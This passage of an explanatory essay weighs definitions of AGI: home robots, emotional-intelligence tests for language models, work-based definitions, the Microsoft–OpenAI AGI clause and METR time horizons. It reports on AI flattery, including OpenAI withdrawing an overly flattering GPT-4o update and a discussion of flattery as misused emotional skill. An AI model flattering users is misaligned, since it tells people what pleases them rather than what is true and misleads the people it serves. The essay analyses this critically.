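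But laundry is the only chore that Sunday considers solved. According to News Anyway's *Sunday Robotics Home Robot Folds Clothes in Unfamiliar Houses with 99.1% Success* (2026), Memo was still learning to vacuum, put away toys, fasten zips and make coffee, and did none of them reliably. An earlier version had already made an espresso in a demonstration, which illustrates why one cup of coffee would be weak evidence.

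Figure's test covered more of what people mean by housework. The company rented 30 homes in the San Francisco Bay Area, according to its founder, who released four hours of video with the announcement (Adcock, 2026). Gulf News' *Robot walks into 30 stranger homes* reports that the company used one version of the model for each task, without adjusting it between houses. The robot could recover from some mistakes without direct human intervention. An attempt counted as a success only if the robot finished the whole task.

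Figure also repeated the test with a model that had the same training on the three chores but had not first learnt from Index, Figure's large collection of data on human behaviour. That model succeeded 9% of the time, compared with 56% for the model trained on Index, according to Market Business News' *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*. This matters to the argument about learning because most of the improvement came from records of what people do with their bodies rather than from the robot's own practice. Still, both models had practised these chores elsewhere, so the test in new homes doesn't show how the robot would have coped with a new chore.

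How often a person has to step in matters as much as the success rate. *Low-Cost Mobile Bimanual Manipulation for Long-Horizon Toilet Cleaning* (2026) reports both for a two-armed robot. Using a model called π0, the robot cleaned the toilet in 60% of attempts by a strict standard and 70% by a more relaxed one. It succeeded in 90% when a person could step in once per attempt, only to move the robot back to a familiar position if it got stuck. So in many of its failures, the robot could have done the rest of the job but couldn't get unstuck by itself. Another model in the study didn't get stuck often enough for help to matter, and typically went through its whole routine without cleaning the toilet.

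*HomeLoop* (2026) tested whether success in one home carries over to others. It put Gemma, an openly available Google model, in charge of a simulated robot and the connected devices around it. Every combination of home and task was known to be possible because an ordinary scripted program had already completed it. Gemma succeeded in 73 of 174 cases across ten new homes, compared with the 105 expected from its success rate on the same tasks in the main test house. In seven of the eight new homes with a cooking task, it also switched off the stove while a resident was using it, which it had never done in the main house. Gemma is far from the strongest model available, so the size of the drop may not apply to other models, but the result suggests that success in a single home is weak evidence that a robot will succeed in others.

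Robots do better in surroundings that suit them. Market Business News reports that an earlier Figure humanoid moved more than 90,000 metal parts in about 1,250 hours at a BMW factory, roughly one every 50 seconds. BMW had added safety barriers and improved the factory's 5G coverage. The robotics company 1X is taking orders for NEO, a $20,000 humanoid for homes, whose owners can book a remote expert to supervise unfamiliar or complicated tasks. Frandino reports in *Can a humanoid robot clean your house?* (2026) that another company, in San Francisco, is relying on humanoids for a house-cleaning service.

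On this evidence, LeCun was right about housework as a whole but would be wrong about some individual chores. A willing ten-year-old can put toys in a basket in a stranger's living room nearly every time and can learn a new chore from a short explanation. No robot in these tests came close to that range of ability.

Robots may be limited more by their hands than by their planning. In *HomeBody*, Huh, Gu and colleagues (2026) connected GPT Astra to a humanoid robot and gave it a memory of where things were and a few ready-made skills, such as walking to a place, picking up an object and opening a drawer. In an unfamiliar kitchen, they asked it to gather the coffee bags and throw away the cartons of spoiled milk and juice. In another demonstration, they asked for some medicine that was out of sight, and it fetched it. Astra chose each step and changed its plan when a step failed, with no extra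 training for the kitchen or the robot. Two demonstrations can't establish how often this would work, but they suggest that a model built mainly for work on a screen can already plan much of the work of tidying up.

It is also unclear what counts as the "system". Memo can fold a shirt and Astra can explain general relativity, but neither can do both. Metaculus requires a single system that is not simply "cobbled together" from specialised parts, and suggests checking whether it can report its progress and name objects while it assembles the car. Astra with borrowed motor skills could probably do that. Someone could object that other programs were moving the arms, but much the same is true of people, who decide to pick up a cup without knowing how they move their fingers.

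## Does AGI need emotional intelligence?

Some definitions of AGI require emotional intelligence, usually as one of several requirements, as in the Tong Test. A robot that fetches medicine, like Huh and colleagues' robot, would be more helpful if it noticed that the patient was afraid to take it.

### What the criterion might demand

The psychologists Peter Salovey and John Mayer introduced a theory of emotional intelligence in 1990 and later divided it into four abilities:

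- perceiving emotions in oneself and others
- using emotions to help with thinking, as when a worried person checks a contract twice
- understanding emotions, such as knowing that disappointment can turn into anger
- managing emotions, which includes calming someone else down

Psychologists disagree about whether emotional intelligence is an ability or a personality trait (Lv, Chen and colleagues, 2026, *Emotional intelligence in large language models is fragmented*). Tests for machines usually treat it as an ability, because an ability can be tested with questions that have better and worse answers. One part of it, using one's moods to think, is hard to apply to a machine because it requires having moods. *AttuneBench* (Lubrano, Sayed and colleagues, 2026) replaces that part with yes-or-no questions about how a chatbot behaved.

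People who say AGI needs emotional intelligence may want any of four things, which are easiest to tell apart with an example. Suppose a colleague has just lost his job.

| Demand | Example | What would test it |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising emotions | telling that he is upset although he says he's fine | his own account of how he felt |
| Choosing a good response | deciding whether to cancel a meeting and stay with him | whether he felt supported and coped better |
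| Sustaining a relationship | asking a month later how the job search is going | his trust and well-being over months |
| Having feelings | being sorry for him | no behaviour would settle it |

The first three demands concern only what a system does, so two systems that gave the same replies to the same people for a year would deserve the same marks. Yet one might have feelings and the other none, unless a feeling is just a way of behaving, which few philosophers now believe. Asking the systems whether they have feelings would not help much. Language models have learnt from people's descriptions of their feelings, so they can produce similar ones whether or not they feel anything, and a company can train the same model to claim feelings or deny them.

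Turing would have replied that nobody can feel another person's feelings either. But each of us knows from our own case that a human brain can produce feelings, and other people have similar brains, which gives us a reason to trust what they report feeling. That reason doesn't apply to a computer. Evidence about a system's internal workings might one day help show whether it has feelings, but researchers would first have to agree on what to look for.

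The fourth demand, consciousness, often goes unstated when people say "AGI". Agüera y Arcas told Musser that many people who use the term are really asking questions such as "does it have a soul or is it conscious?" No test score could answer that, so someone who has this question in mind may seem to move the threshold each time a machine passes a test, even though her question hasn't changed. The oldest definition, Gubrud's, did not require consciousness.

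### How much it counts in the two main frameworks

Burnell and colleagues include social cognition among their ten faculties and divide it into three parts. Social perception means interpreting cues such as facial expressions, tone of voice and body language. Theory of mind is the ability to work out what others believe, want or feel. Social skills are the ability to understand and act on social norms, and include cooperation, negotiation, deception and persuasion. The list does not include comforting someone as a separate item.

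They classify the expression of emotion separately, under speech, and define it as varying the pitch, stress and speed of the voice. A system therefore gets credit for sounding sorry even if it doesn't feel sorry.

*A Definition of AGI* gives social abilities much less weight. Theory of mind, which it treats as part of on-the-spot reasoning, is worth two points out of 100, and GPT-5 got both. The sample question is about belief and involves no emotion. Mary picks up a can of crisps that have gone mouldy, and the system has to say whether she is likely to know. Emotions appear only in recognising facial expressions, which is a small part of image recognition, and in quickly choosing the angriest of several voices, which is a test of speed. A system could apparently score 100% without being able to console anybody.

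Hendrycks and colleagues did not include emotional intelligence among their ten broad abilities, which is a strange omission for a definition based on a well-educated adult. The 2018 version of CHC theory had even added it as a tentative broad ability.

### Results on the standard tests

The best-known evidence that language models have emotional intelligence comes from *Large language models are proficient in solving and creating emotional intelligence tests* (Schlegel, Sommer and Mortillaro, 2025). The three psychologists gave six models, including GPT-4, o1 and DeepSeek V3, five tests designed for people. Each model took each test ten times. In a typical question, an unpleasant supervisor leaves Alfonso's workplace, and the test-taker must say whether Alfonso will probably feel joy, hope, regret, relief or sadness.

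| Test | Task | People | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| STEM | choose the most effective action in an upsetting situation | 52% | 78% |
| STEU | match a situation with the emotion it causes | 60% | 78% |
| GEMOK-Blends | name the two emotions in a longer story | 67% | 85% |
| GECo, regulation | choose helpful thoughts about one's own setback at work | 56% | 86% |
| GECo, management | deal with a colleague's or client's emotions | 45% | 75% |

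The models averaged 81% and people 56%. The human figures come from the tests' original studies, in which most participants were students. In a later part of the work, 467 adults averaged 62% on the original tests, two of which were shortened. This is a fairer comparison, and the adults still scored well below the models' average.

A score on these tests partly measures agreement with psychologists. For the STEM, experts decided which answers were correct, and for the other tests the answers came largely from theories of emotion and conflict. A model that has learned those theories has an advantage over a student who hasn't read them. In one question on the management test, a colleague who has just lost his job starts crying ten minutes before a meeting. The options include listening to him at the risk of being a little late, and cancelling the meeting to have coffee with him. Kind and sensible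 people could disagree about which option is best, so the human average of 45% may depend as much on the answer key as on people's emotional intelligence.

The models may also have been trained on the test questions. Schlegel and colleagues did not test for this, and the full questions for the first three tests are available online. But the models beat people by an average of about 21 points on those three tests and by 30 on the two GECo tests, for which the paper gives no public list. If memorised answers explained the lead, it should have been larger on the public tests. This isn't conclusive, because the tests differ in other ways and the GECo questions could have leaked too.

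Memory alone also doesn't easily explain how GPT-4 could write new questions. Schlegel and colleagues told it the correct answers to the questions it had got wrong, then asked it for new versions of all five tests. Another 434 people compared the 105 new scenarios with the old ones and found no close match for 88% of the new ones. People who took both versions averaged 62% on the old tests and 63% on the new ones. GPT-4 could evidently write recognizable emotional situations, but it couldn't reliably predict how difficult people would find them, and the averages were close because its errors cancelled out. Its version of the STEM was far too easy (people scored 93%, compared with 69% on the original), and its version of GEMOK-Blends was much too hard (47%, compared with 68%).

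### Voices and faces

All these questions were in writing. The GECo also has a part that tests whether people can recognise emotions from non-verbal cues, but Schlegel and colleagues left it out. In a written story, the writer has already picked out many of the cues that a reader would otherwise have to notice, so "His heartbeat quickens" is easier to interpret than the sight of a man standing silently by a window.

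They do cite a 2018 review for the claim that software can recognise emotions in video and audio about as accurately as people. That software was specialised, so it would count as narrow AI on Morris and colleagues' grid. It is also unclear which emotion is the correct label for a given face. *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (Barrett and colleagues, 2019) reviewed the research on people and concluded that facial movements are not a reliable guide to emotion. People often don't scowl when they are angry, and they scowl for other reasons, such as concentrating. A program can therefore agree with human judges about a photograph when both are wrong about what the person felt.

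Some of the strongest general-purpose models still misread simple pictures. Until researchers test these models on live voices and faces, and compare their answers with what the speakers say they felt, high scores on written questions should count only as evidence of how well they handle emotion in text.

### Does knowing the right answer lead to good conduct?

Schlegel and colleagues suggest that AI may be more consistent than people, who know how to behave but don't always do so when tired or in a bad mood. They did not test this in conversation, and later experiments cast doubt on it.

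Lv and colleagues tested nine models from 2025 on 480 items in English and Chinese. Some items had right answers, such as naming an emotion or judging how serious a crisis was. For others, the model had to reply to someone in distress, and the researchers ranked the replies by comparing them in pairs. GPT-5 came second on the questions with right answers in both languages, but in dialogue it came eighth in English and last in Chinese. Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 came sixth on the English questions with right answers but first in English dialogue, where it won almost 99% of its decided comparisons with GPT-5.

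In one scenario, a woman prepares a candlelit dinner for her wedding anniversary. Her husband comes home late without a present, although he had remembered the birthday of a colleague's wife. ByteDance's Doubao described the hurt she hadn't expressed. GPT-5 briefly acknowledged her feelings and then listed communication techniques. Still, some people would prefer the list, and a judge who has never met the woman can't know whether she is one of them.

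Lubrano and colleagues avoided this problem by asking the person in the conversation. Eleven American adults held 200 conversations with chatbots on topics such as money and friendship. They recorded their emotions as they went, and at each turn compared the chatbot's reply with a revised reply and one they had written themselves. Eleven newer models then predicted the participants' emotions and preferences. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 was best at predicting which of two replies a person preferred, but it was right only 65% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. It was the worst at predicting yes-or-no answers about what the person wanted the chatbot to do. Five models tended, if anything, to rank the replies in the wrong order.

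Three people also tried to predict the preferences in seven of the conversations, and scored between 50% and 72%. The best model averaged 66.5% on the same seven. The sample is tiny, but it suggests that people, like models, find it hard to know what sort of comfort a stranger wants. More worryingly, all 11 models were worse at following the emotions of participants who had a mental health diagnosis, although the mood scale may also have suited those participants less well.

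Both groups of researchers conclude that emotional intelligence in models is several separate skills. This is probably right, but it doesn't clearly distinguish models from people. Among the people Schlegel and colleagues tested, scores on one standard emotional intelligence test had an average correlation of only 0.32 with scores on another.

People too can know how to act well in social situations and still fail to do it. Saver and Damasio (1991) described a man, E.V.R., who had lost part of the front of his brain in an operation to remove a tumour. He did as well as healthy people, or better, when asked to think of solutions to social problems and predict their consequences. But in his own life he made one disastrous decision after another and could not keep a job. Psychologists who relied on a written test would have badly misjudged E.V.R., and they could misjudge a language model in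 the same way.

### How models compare with human helpers

When people don't know who wrote a supportive message, they tend to rate AI's messages above those of other people. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026) cites a meta-analysis that found an advantage of about half a standard deviation for short empathic replies. In *Empathy on Demand* (2026), a study of verbal harassment, AI's replies averaged 5.43 for making people feel heard, compared with 4.39 for replies from untrained people and 4.15 for those from human experts. The experts may have done no better than the untrained people because a single written reply gives them little opportunity to use their expertise.

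The advantage often shrinks or disappears when people know the source. According to *Practicing with Language Models Cultivates Human Empathic Communication* (2026), most people feel less heard and supported once they learn that a message came from an AI. Shi and colleagues asked participants to recall an emotional experience and say whether they would rather discuss it with a person or an AI. They then assigned each participant a partner at random, told them which kind it was, and let them exchange messages for five minutes. The AI was GPT-4o in one experiment and Claude Opus 4.6 in the other. Only the participants who had wanted an AI rated it above the human listeners.

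The quality of support therefore depends partly on what the recipient believes, which no test of the AI alone can measure. The human listeners were also other participants with no special training, so the experiments compare AI with willing strangers, not with close friends or good nurses, who would be a harder standard.

*AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions* (Kleinert, Waldschütz and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments on how friendships begin. In these experiments, 492 students spent about 15 minutes exchanging answers to increasingly personal questions with a partner. In the deeper conversations, students who thought their partner was human felt closer to an AI than to a real person. Students who thought their partner was an AI felt less close to it, but still closer than before they began.

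Although the students thought they were having a conversation, no partner responded to anything they wrote. The researchers had collected all the partners' answers in advance, from six people and from Google's older model PaLM 2. The AI seems to have won by revealing more about itself, but everything it revealed was fiction, because its instructions were to invent six students and answer as them. The study is good evidence that a model can write appealing personal disclosures, but it provides very little evidence about whether a model can listen.

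Longer studies come closer to testing a relationship. *AI-generated vs. human therapist feedback in internet-based CBT for social anxiety disorder* (Hlynsson, Andersson and Carlbring, 2026) reports a nine-week Swedish trial with 263 patients. Some received weekly written feedback from a therapist and others from an OpenAI model, and the researchers misled half of each group about the source. A psychologist checked every AI message before sending it but never changed one. The AI and human feedback groups did not differ significantly in symptoms or in how well patients felt they were working with whoever was helping them. Patients' beliefs about the source made no significant difference either, although before treatment they had expected less from an AI.

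The trial did not establish that AI feedback was as good. It ended early with little more than half the planned patients, and the results left open the possibility that AI feedback was worse by more than the researchers' limit of 3.3 points on a 68-point scale. All the treated patients also worked through the same nine lessons, so the feedback can explain only part of their improvement. Kabrel (2025) argues in *When can AI psychotherapy be considered comparable to human psychotherapy?* that even equal relief from symptoms would not make the two kinds of therapy interchangeable. For AGI, the more relevant limitation is that nine weekly letters are a very limited relationship. The trial did not test whether the model could remember a quarrel from months earlier or apologise for its part in one.

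### Is flattery a lack of skill?

In a 28-day study with OpenAI, Shi and colleagues had 981 people talk to an AI for five minutes a day. When the conversations turned personal, participants became more willing to discuss personal matters with an AI and less willing to discuss them with people. The AI may have been a good listener, but a system that only pleases its users could produce the same result. Unlike such a system, a wise friend sometimes says unwelcome things or suggests talking to someone else.

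Burnell and colleagues distinguish between what a system can do and what it tends to do, which suggests that a model that flatters people may still have emotional intelligence. To flatter someone well, a system has to work out what they would like to hear, which takes some of the skills that make up emotional intelligence. Similarly, a confidence trickster may understand a victim's feelings better than the victim's family does. The paper's list of social skills includes both deception and persuasion, with a warning that they could be harmful.

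In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because it had made the model too flattering. OpenAI later explained that it had given weight to users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in training. The update was small and the model had behaved better a week earlier, so the update seems much more likely to have changed the model's habits than to have removed its understanding of people.

Examiners can test whether a model that flatters users lacks emotional skill or misuses it. They can show the model a flattering reply that somebody else wrote and ask whether it would help the person who received it. If the model identifies the harm but still writes such replies itself, it has the skill and misuses it; otherwise, it lacks the skill. Both are equally bad for the user, but only a lack of skill counts against a system under definitions of AGI that concern ability.

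But flattery makes several of the tests less trustworthy. Lubrano and colleagues acknowledge that a high score on their benchmark means accurately predicting what participants preferred, and people sometimes prefer flattery. Ratings of closeness or of feeling heard have the same weakness. The symptom changes that Hlynsson and colleagues measured are better evidence, because flattery can't reduce a patient's fear of parties as easily as it can raise a rating.

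### Can someone be generally intelligent without it?

The main argument for requiring emotional intelligence is that much human work depends on it. A teacher has to notice that a pupil is ashamed of not understanding, and a manager has to tell two rivals something neither wants to hear. Burnell and colleagues expect a system with poor social understanding to do badly in complicated dealings with people. Emotional intelligence also fits Legg and Goertzel's short definition of AGI, since comforting a friend is surely something people can typically do.

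One argument against requiring emotional intelligence is that people can be bad at it and still be intelligent. *The Emotional Intelligence of the GPT-4 Large Language Model* treats emotional and general intelligence as separate, saying that AI agents need both. Adolphs and colleagues (1994) studied a woman, S.M., after a rare disease had destroyed her amygdalae, two small structures deep in the brain. She had great difficulty recognising fear in faces, but her intelligence was in the normal range. Few people would conclude that she lacked general intelligence, or that Stephen Hawking lacked it because he was paralysed.

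S.M.'s case is persuasive about one skill but weaker as an argument about emotional intelligence as a whole, because she could recognise many other emotions and understood a good deal about the people around her. Someone who understood nothing about what others felt or wanted could not follow most novels, settle a dispute or explain why a joke had caused offence. It would be odd to call that person's abilities general, even if they were a brilliant mathematician. E.V.R. is a harder case, because his IQ remained high while his life fell apart. Damasio thought E.V.R. chose badly because his emotions no longer marked some options as better than others. If so, people need feelings to act sensibly, but a machine might rank its options in another way. An examiner could find out by watching what it chose.

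A reasonable version of the criterion would therefore require roughly ordinary human skill at recognising and responding to emotions, but would not require having feelings. This is a modest requirement, since people got over a third of the questions wrong on the standard tests, and one of the three who tried to predict strangers' preferences did no better than chance. The best models probably already meet it in short written exchanges, but they have not yet shown that they can do so when reading a face or keeping up a friendship for a year.

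## Does AGI mean doing most paid work?

Many companies and forecasters define AGI by the work it can replace, which means they don't have to decide whether intelligence includes emotional and physical skills. The best-known definition of this kind is in OpenAI's 2018 charter, which defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work".

This definition is attractive because paid work is so varied that a system able to do most of it would have to be fairly general, and because such a system would change society whether or not it had anything like a mind. But whether a system meets the definition also depends on the labour market. If millions of programmers retrained as nurses, a system that could program but couldn't nurse would be further from AGI than before, even though the system itself hadn't changed.

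### OpenAI's wording

"Highly autonomous" presumably excludes a system that does good work only under supervision, but the charter doesn't specify how long the system must work alone or how much checking it may need. *The OpenAI Mission*, by two of OpenAI's founders, Brockman and Sutskever, uses "automated systems" instead. That is a weaker condition, since ordinary payroll software is automated. OpenAI's *Our vision for the future of AGI* doesn't mention work in its definition of AGI, which is "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans".

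"Systems" is plural, so a collection of specialised programs might qualify together, with one reviewing contracts and another designing bridges. The effect on workers would be much the same as from a single system, but few people would call the collection a general intelligence.

The charter's phrase "outperform humans" doesn't specify which humans. Morris and colleagues matched the charter to the 99th percentile of skilled adults, but an employer might replace a typical worker with a system only slightly better than her. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a study for the research organisation RAND, requires only work "at or above human level", though it describes its definition as similar to the charter's.

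The phrase also ignores price. An AI that translated slightly worse than a person at a hundredth of the cost would replace many translators without outperforming them. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes a way to include cost, proposed by METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems. An AI's "expenditure horizon" is the budget at which it and a person achieve the same improvement. The AI is better value below that budget, and the person is better value above it. METR tried this on a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, where people's work cost very roughly $2,500 for each 1% gain in speed. The six AI models had horizons between $0 and $3,300, so even the best of them was better value only for small improvements.

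"Economically valuable work" leaves out unpaid work, such as bringing up one's own children. It also needs a date, because the work people do changes over time. Machines already do most of the farm work that people did in 1800. Ordinary automation gradually brings the threshold for AGI closer if the list of work stays fixed, but updating the list every year removes the jobs that machines have taken over and moves the threshold away again.

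### Most of what?

"Most" could refer to tasks, jobs or wages, and the choice can change whether an AI counts as AGI. Suppose an economy has 100 workers who all work the same hours, and an AI outperforms people at some of their tasks, with each task weighted by the time it takes.

| Occupation | Workers | Annual wage | Share of working time in which the AI does better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programmers | 20 | $120,000 | 90% |
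| Clerks | 25 | $50,000 | 100% |
| Builders | 55 | $40,000 | 0% |

Here are four ways to work out whether the AI does "most" of the work:

- Tasks: (18 + 25) ÷ 100 = 43% of working time, so it isn't an AGI.
- Whole jobs: only the clerks' jobs are complete, so 25 ÷ 100 = 25%, and it isn't an AGI.
- Wages: ($2.16 million + $1.25 million) ÷ $5.85 million = 58%, so it is an AGI.
- Whole jobs, leaving out physical work: 25 ÷ 45 = 56%, so it is an AGI.

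Measuring work by wages probably fits "economically valuable" best, because an hour of a programmer's time then counts three times as much as an hour of a builder's. But wages would change once the AI was on sale. If it did clerks' work for a few dollars a day, that work would soon have little market value, so the measure would have to use wages from before the AI arrived.

Counting whole jobs is the strictest method. The programmers keep their jobs because the AI can't do 10% of the work, which might be finding out what a client really wants. Each could perhaps finish far more projects than before. Employers might then need fewer programmers, depending on how much more software people want to buy. Counting whole jobs is therefore a better guide to whether a machine can replace a person than to how many people will lose their jobs.

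### Remote work and "powerful AI"

The charter makes no exception for physical work, so read literally, it includes the builders, but many people leave them out. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* describes AGI as AI that can replace most workers, "or at least most remote workers". In the example, that qualification raises the share of whole jobs from 25% to 56%.

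The restriction makes practical sense because an AI could take over a remote job without any change to the workplace. An employer who has never met a remote employee sees only messages, calls and files. This resembles the Turing test, except that the employer assigns real work and has months to judge its quality.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, finds the term AGI imprecise and prefers "powerful AI", which he described in the essay "Machines of Loving Grace" (2024). Such a system would be smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, including biology, programming and writing. It could use a computer in every way a remote worker can, and spend hours, days or weeks on a task by itself, asking questions when necessary. It would have no body but could operate robots and laboratory equipment through a computer. Amodei also assumed its owners could run millions of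 copies, each working 10 to 100 times as fast as a person.

Amodei's definition of powerful AI demands less physical work than the charter's definition but much more ability. A system that matched the typical accountant, lawyer and programmer could replace many remote workers and still be far less capable than a Nobel Prize winner. The number and speed of the copies depend mainly on computer chips, so a chip shortage could keep a system from qualifying however intelligent it was. Counting copies suits Amodei's purpose of predicting how fast AI could advance science and medicine, but it is less useful for judging whether one system is generally intelligent.

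### The contract between Microsoft and OpenAI

For several years, valuable legal rights depended on the meaning of AGI. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) follows the wording from 2019, when OpenAI agreed to license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" to Microsoft. Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to the technology if OpenAI achieved AGI. This gave OpenAI a reason to announce AGI early and Microsoft a reason to deny it.

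| Terms | What they fixed | What they left open |
|---|---|---|
| July 2019 | Microsoft's rights covered technology that came before AGI | what AGI was |
| 2023 agreement, reported in December 2024 | AGI required systems able to earn about $100 billion in profit | how to prove that a system could earn it |
| October 2025 | OpenAI would declare AGI and an independent panel of experts would verify it | the panel's criteria, at least in public |
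| April 2026 | OpenAI's payments would run through 2030 and Microsoft's licence through 2032 | what AGI was, though the payments no longer depended on it |

The $100 billion was the maximum total profit that OpenAI's earliest investors, including Microsoft, were entitled to receive. This threshold made some sense in a contract, because Microsoft would lose its rights only when the investors could expect their full return. But it was a poor definition of AGI. A narrow system that discovered a few best-selling drugs might qualify, while a system that could do any job might not if competition from similar systems kept its profits low. The condition also depended on a system's ability to make the profits, so the two companies could have disagreed about its expected sales.

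The 2025 terms replaced a numerical test for AGI with verification by a panel of experts. Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until the panel verified AGI or until the end of 2030, whichever came first. The end date limited the damage a disagreement could do, but the panel would still have needed a definition of AGI. In February 2026 the companies said the contractual definition had not changed, but they did not publish it.

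Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, argues that anyone assessing a definition of AGI should ask who wrote it, who certifies the result and who can revise it. A definition from a company that profits from one verdict may be right, but it is a doubtful public standard, like a safety rule written by the firm it regulates. Having an independent panel certify the result does little to fix this if the interested companies still write the definition.

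Under the terms of April 2026, OpenAI pays Microsoft the same percentage of its revenue as before, up to a cap, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison concludes from this phrase that the AGI clause is dead, as did The Verge. They are surely right about the payments. Dates and a cap let both companies plan, and no panel of experts has to decide whether AGI has arrived. *GPT-6 Astra è davvero AGI o non siamo ancora capaci di misurarla?* (Ballerano, 2026) reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, suggested in September 2026 that one could speak of AGI with GPT-6 Astra. By then, the size of the payments no longer depended on whether he was right.

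### How wording changes forecasts

In 2023 Katja Grace and colleagues asked thousands of AI researchers when machines would be able to do human work. The median answer was 2047 for unaided machines being able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and 2116 for full automation of labour.

Sarma and colleagues explain the 69-year difference by saying that full automation also requires businesses to adopt the technology. The questionnaire doesn't support this explanation, because respondents were supposed to consider feasibility and ignore adoption. For full automation, they estimated when machines could carry out every occupation better and more cheaply than people. Occupations consist of tasks, so machines that could do every task should be able to do every occupation, and the two dates ought to be close together. Perhaps "task" makes people think of something short and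 definite, such as reading an X-ray, while "occupation" makes them think of a surgeon who is responsible for a patient.

Sarma and colleagues report that how a question is asked can change the answer by 10 to 15 years, even when the definition stays the same. For example, researchers can ask for the year by which something has a 50% chance of happening, or for its chance of happening by a particular year.

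The dates themselves are now mainly of historical interest. The researchers answered in 2023, when GPT-4 was one of the best models available. Their median forecasts had moved since the previous year's survey from 2060 to 2047 for tasks and from 2164 to 2116 for labour. In early 2026, Sarma and colleagues still described the 2023 survey as the most recent large one. By then, prediction markets and models based on growth in computing power had central estimates in the 2030s.

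Better definitions would not remove all the disagreement. Sarma and colleagues found that people with similar training who worked in the same organisation and looked at the same data often reached very different conclusions.

### How long a task can an agent complete?

Aguilera Briones found that economic definitions of AGI can't be used to judge whether a system is AGI without evidence that AI can substitute for labour. Much of the public debate relies on METR's estimates of the "time horizon" of AI agents, systems that take a series of actions to complete a task.

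METR starts with more than 200 tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and estimates how long each would take a skilled person. It runs an agent six times on every task and fits a curve to the results. In a simplified form, the curve is:

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)ᵏ)

Here t is the time the task takes a person, and k controls how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is 50%, so h is the 50% time horizon. The 80% horizon is always shorter. With k = 1, it is a quarter as long.

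In *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, Lee (2026) gives 50% horizons of about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5, 4 minutes for GPT-4, 3 hours for GPT-5 and 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. By May, the figure had reached about 16 hours with Claude Mythos Preview. At 80% reliability, that model's horizon was about 4 hours, according to Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*.

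These are the times people would need, and agents usually finish much faster. A 50% horizon also doesn't mean an agent has an even chance on every task of that length. In METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. An employer who knew which tasks GPT-5 always completed could rely on it for those.

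The rapid growth is well established, but the latest figures are rough. The likely range for Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours. METR (2026) put the doubling time since 2023 at 131 days, though it had timed people on only 5 of its 31 longest tasks and estimated the rest. It considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable because the best models can now do nearly all of its tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) again reported fast progress that was becoming harder to measure.

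In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus objects that 50% success is a low standard and doesn't show that a system can work reliably. METR replies that the 80% horizon has grown at a similar rate, which is evidence of progress but not that AI can replace workers. If Mythos Preview's curve had k = 1 and held at higher reliability, which nobody has tested, its horizon would fall from 16 hours at 50% success to about 50 minutes at 95% and 10 minutes at 99%. Many employers would want at least 95% reliability from someone whose work they didn't check.

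The tasks are also tidier than most jobs. A computer can score them, and they rarely involve other people. Witkin adds in *Against the METR graph* that few of them penalize mistakes. METR acknowledges all this and says that an 8-hour horizon doesn't mean AI can do a professional's day of work. METR compares AI with a capable person new to the project, such as a freelancer or someone in their first week at a company.

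Naam's evidence comes from real work inside two AI companies, where models reached 80% success only on tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure is higher than the one OpenAI published because Naam adjusted for vague requests and faulty tools. Estimates based on METR's method would have been 41 times longer for Google and 33 times longer for OpenAI.

Part of this gap arises because an expert who knows the project may be up to ten times faster than METR's newcomers, so the same task counts as shorter. Even a tenfold difference would leave a factor of three or four unexplained. Employees also choose which tasks to give the AI and may choose harder ones as it improves, which would hold down its success rate. But Naam's figures are more relevant to whether AI can replace experienced staff, because they compare it with those staff.

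### Freelance projects and office work

Software is only a small part of paid work. The Remote Labor Index covers 240 projects that freelancers had completed for clients in 23 fields, including architecture, game development and animation. The projects are worth more than $140,000 in total, according to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index*. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) reports that the average project took a professional 29 hours. Human judges compare the AI's work with the professional's, and the AI succeeds if a reasonable client would find its version at least as good.

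The best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects when the test came out. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8% by July 2026. Better conditions probably explain some of the rise. The first agents had an hour and little suitable software, while the later ones had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional programs and a second agent to criticise their drafts. The choice of model still mattered a good deal, because GPT-5.5 scored only 6.3% under similar conditions, though with a smaller budget.

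The agents did no worse on projects that had taken people longer. Current agents can't transcribe a piece of music, which a professional can do quickly, but they can finish some programming and digital art projects in minutes that would take a person hours. The time a task takes people is therefore a poor measure of its difficulty for agents across occupations, and METR's time horizons can't be converted into a share of the job market.

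Scores also depend on who marks the work. An automated judge passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, nearly three times as many as the human judges did. For one bathroom design, GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture from an image generator together with a malformed 3D model. To catch the flaw, a judge had to open the 3D model in the right program, which AI judges often can't do well.

Other tests use office work. OpenAI's GDPval has tasks from 44 occupations, and researchers at Berkeley created Agents' Last Exam to check predictions that AI would soon surpass people in almost all jobs, according to PYMNTS's *AI Agents Fail 3 Out of 4 Real Job Tasks*. Under30CEO's *AI Benchmarks Reality Check* describes GDPx, a test by the research firm SemiAnalysis. The Decoder covers two more in *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work* and *500 investment bankers review AI outputs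 and find none ready*.

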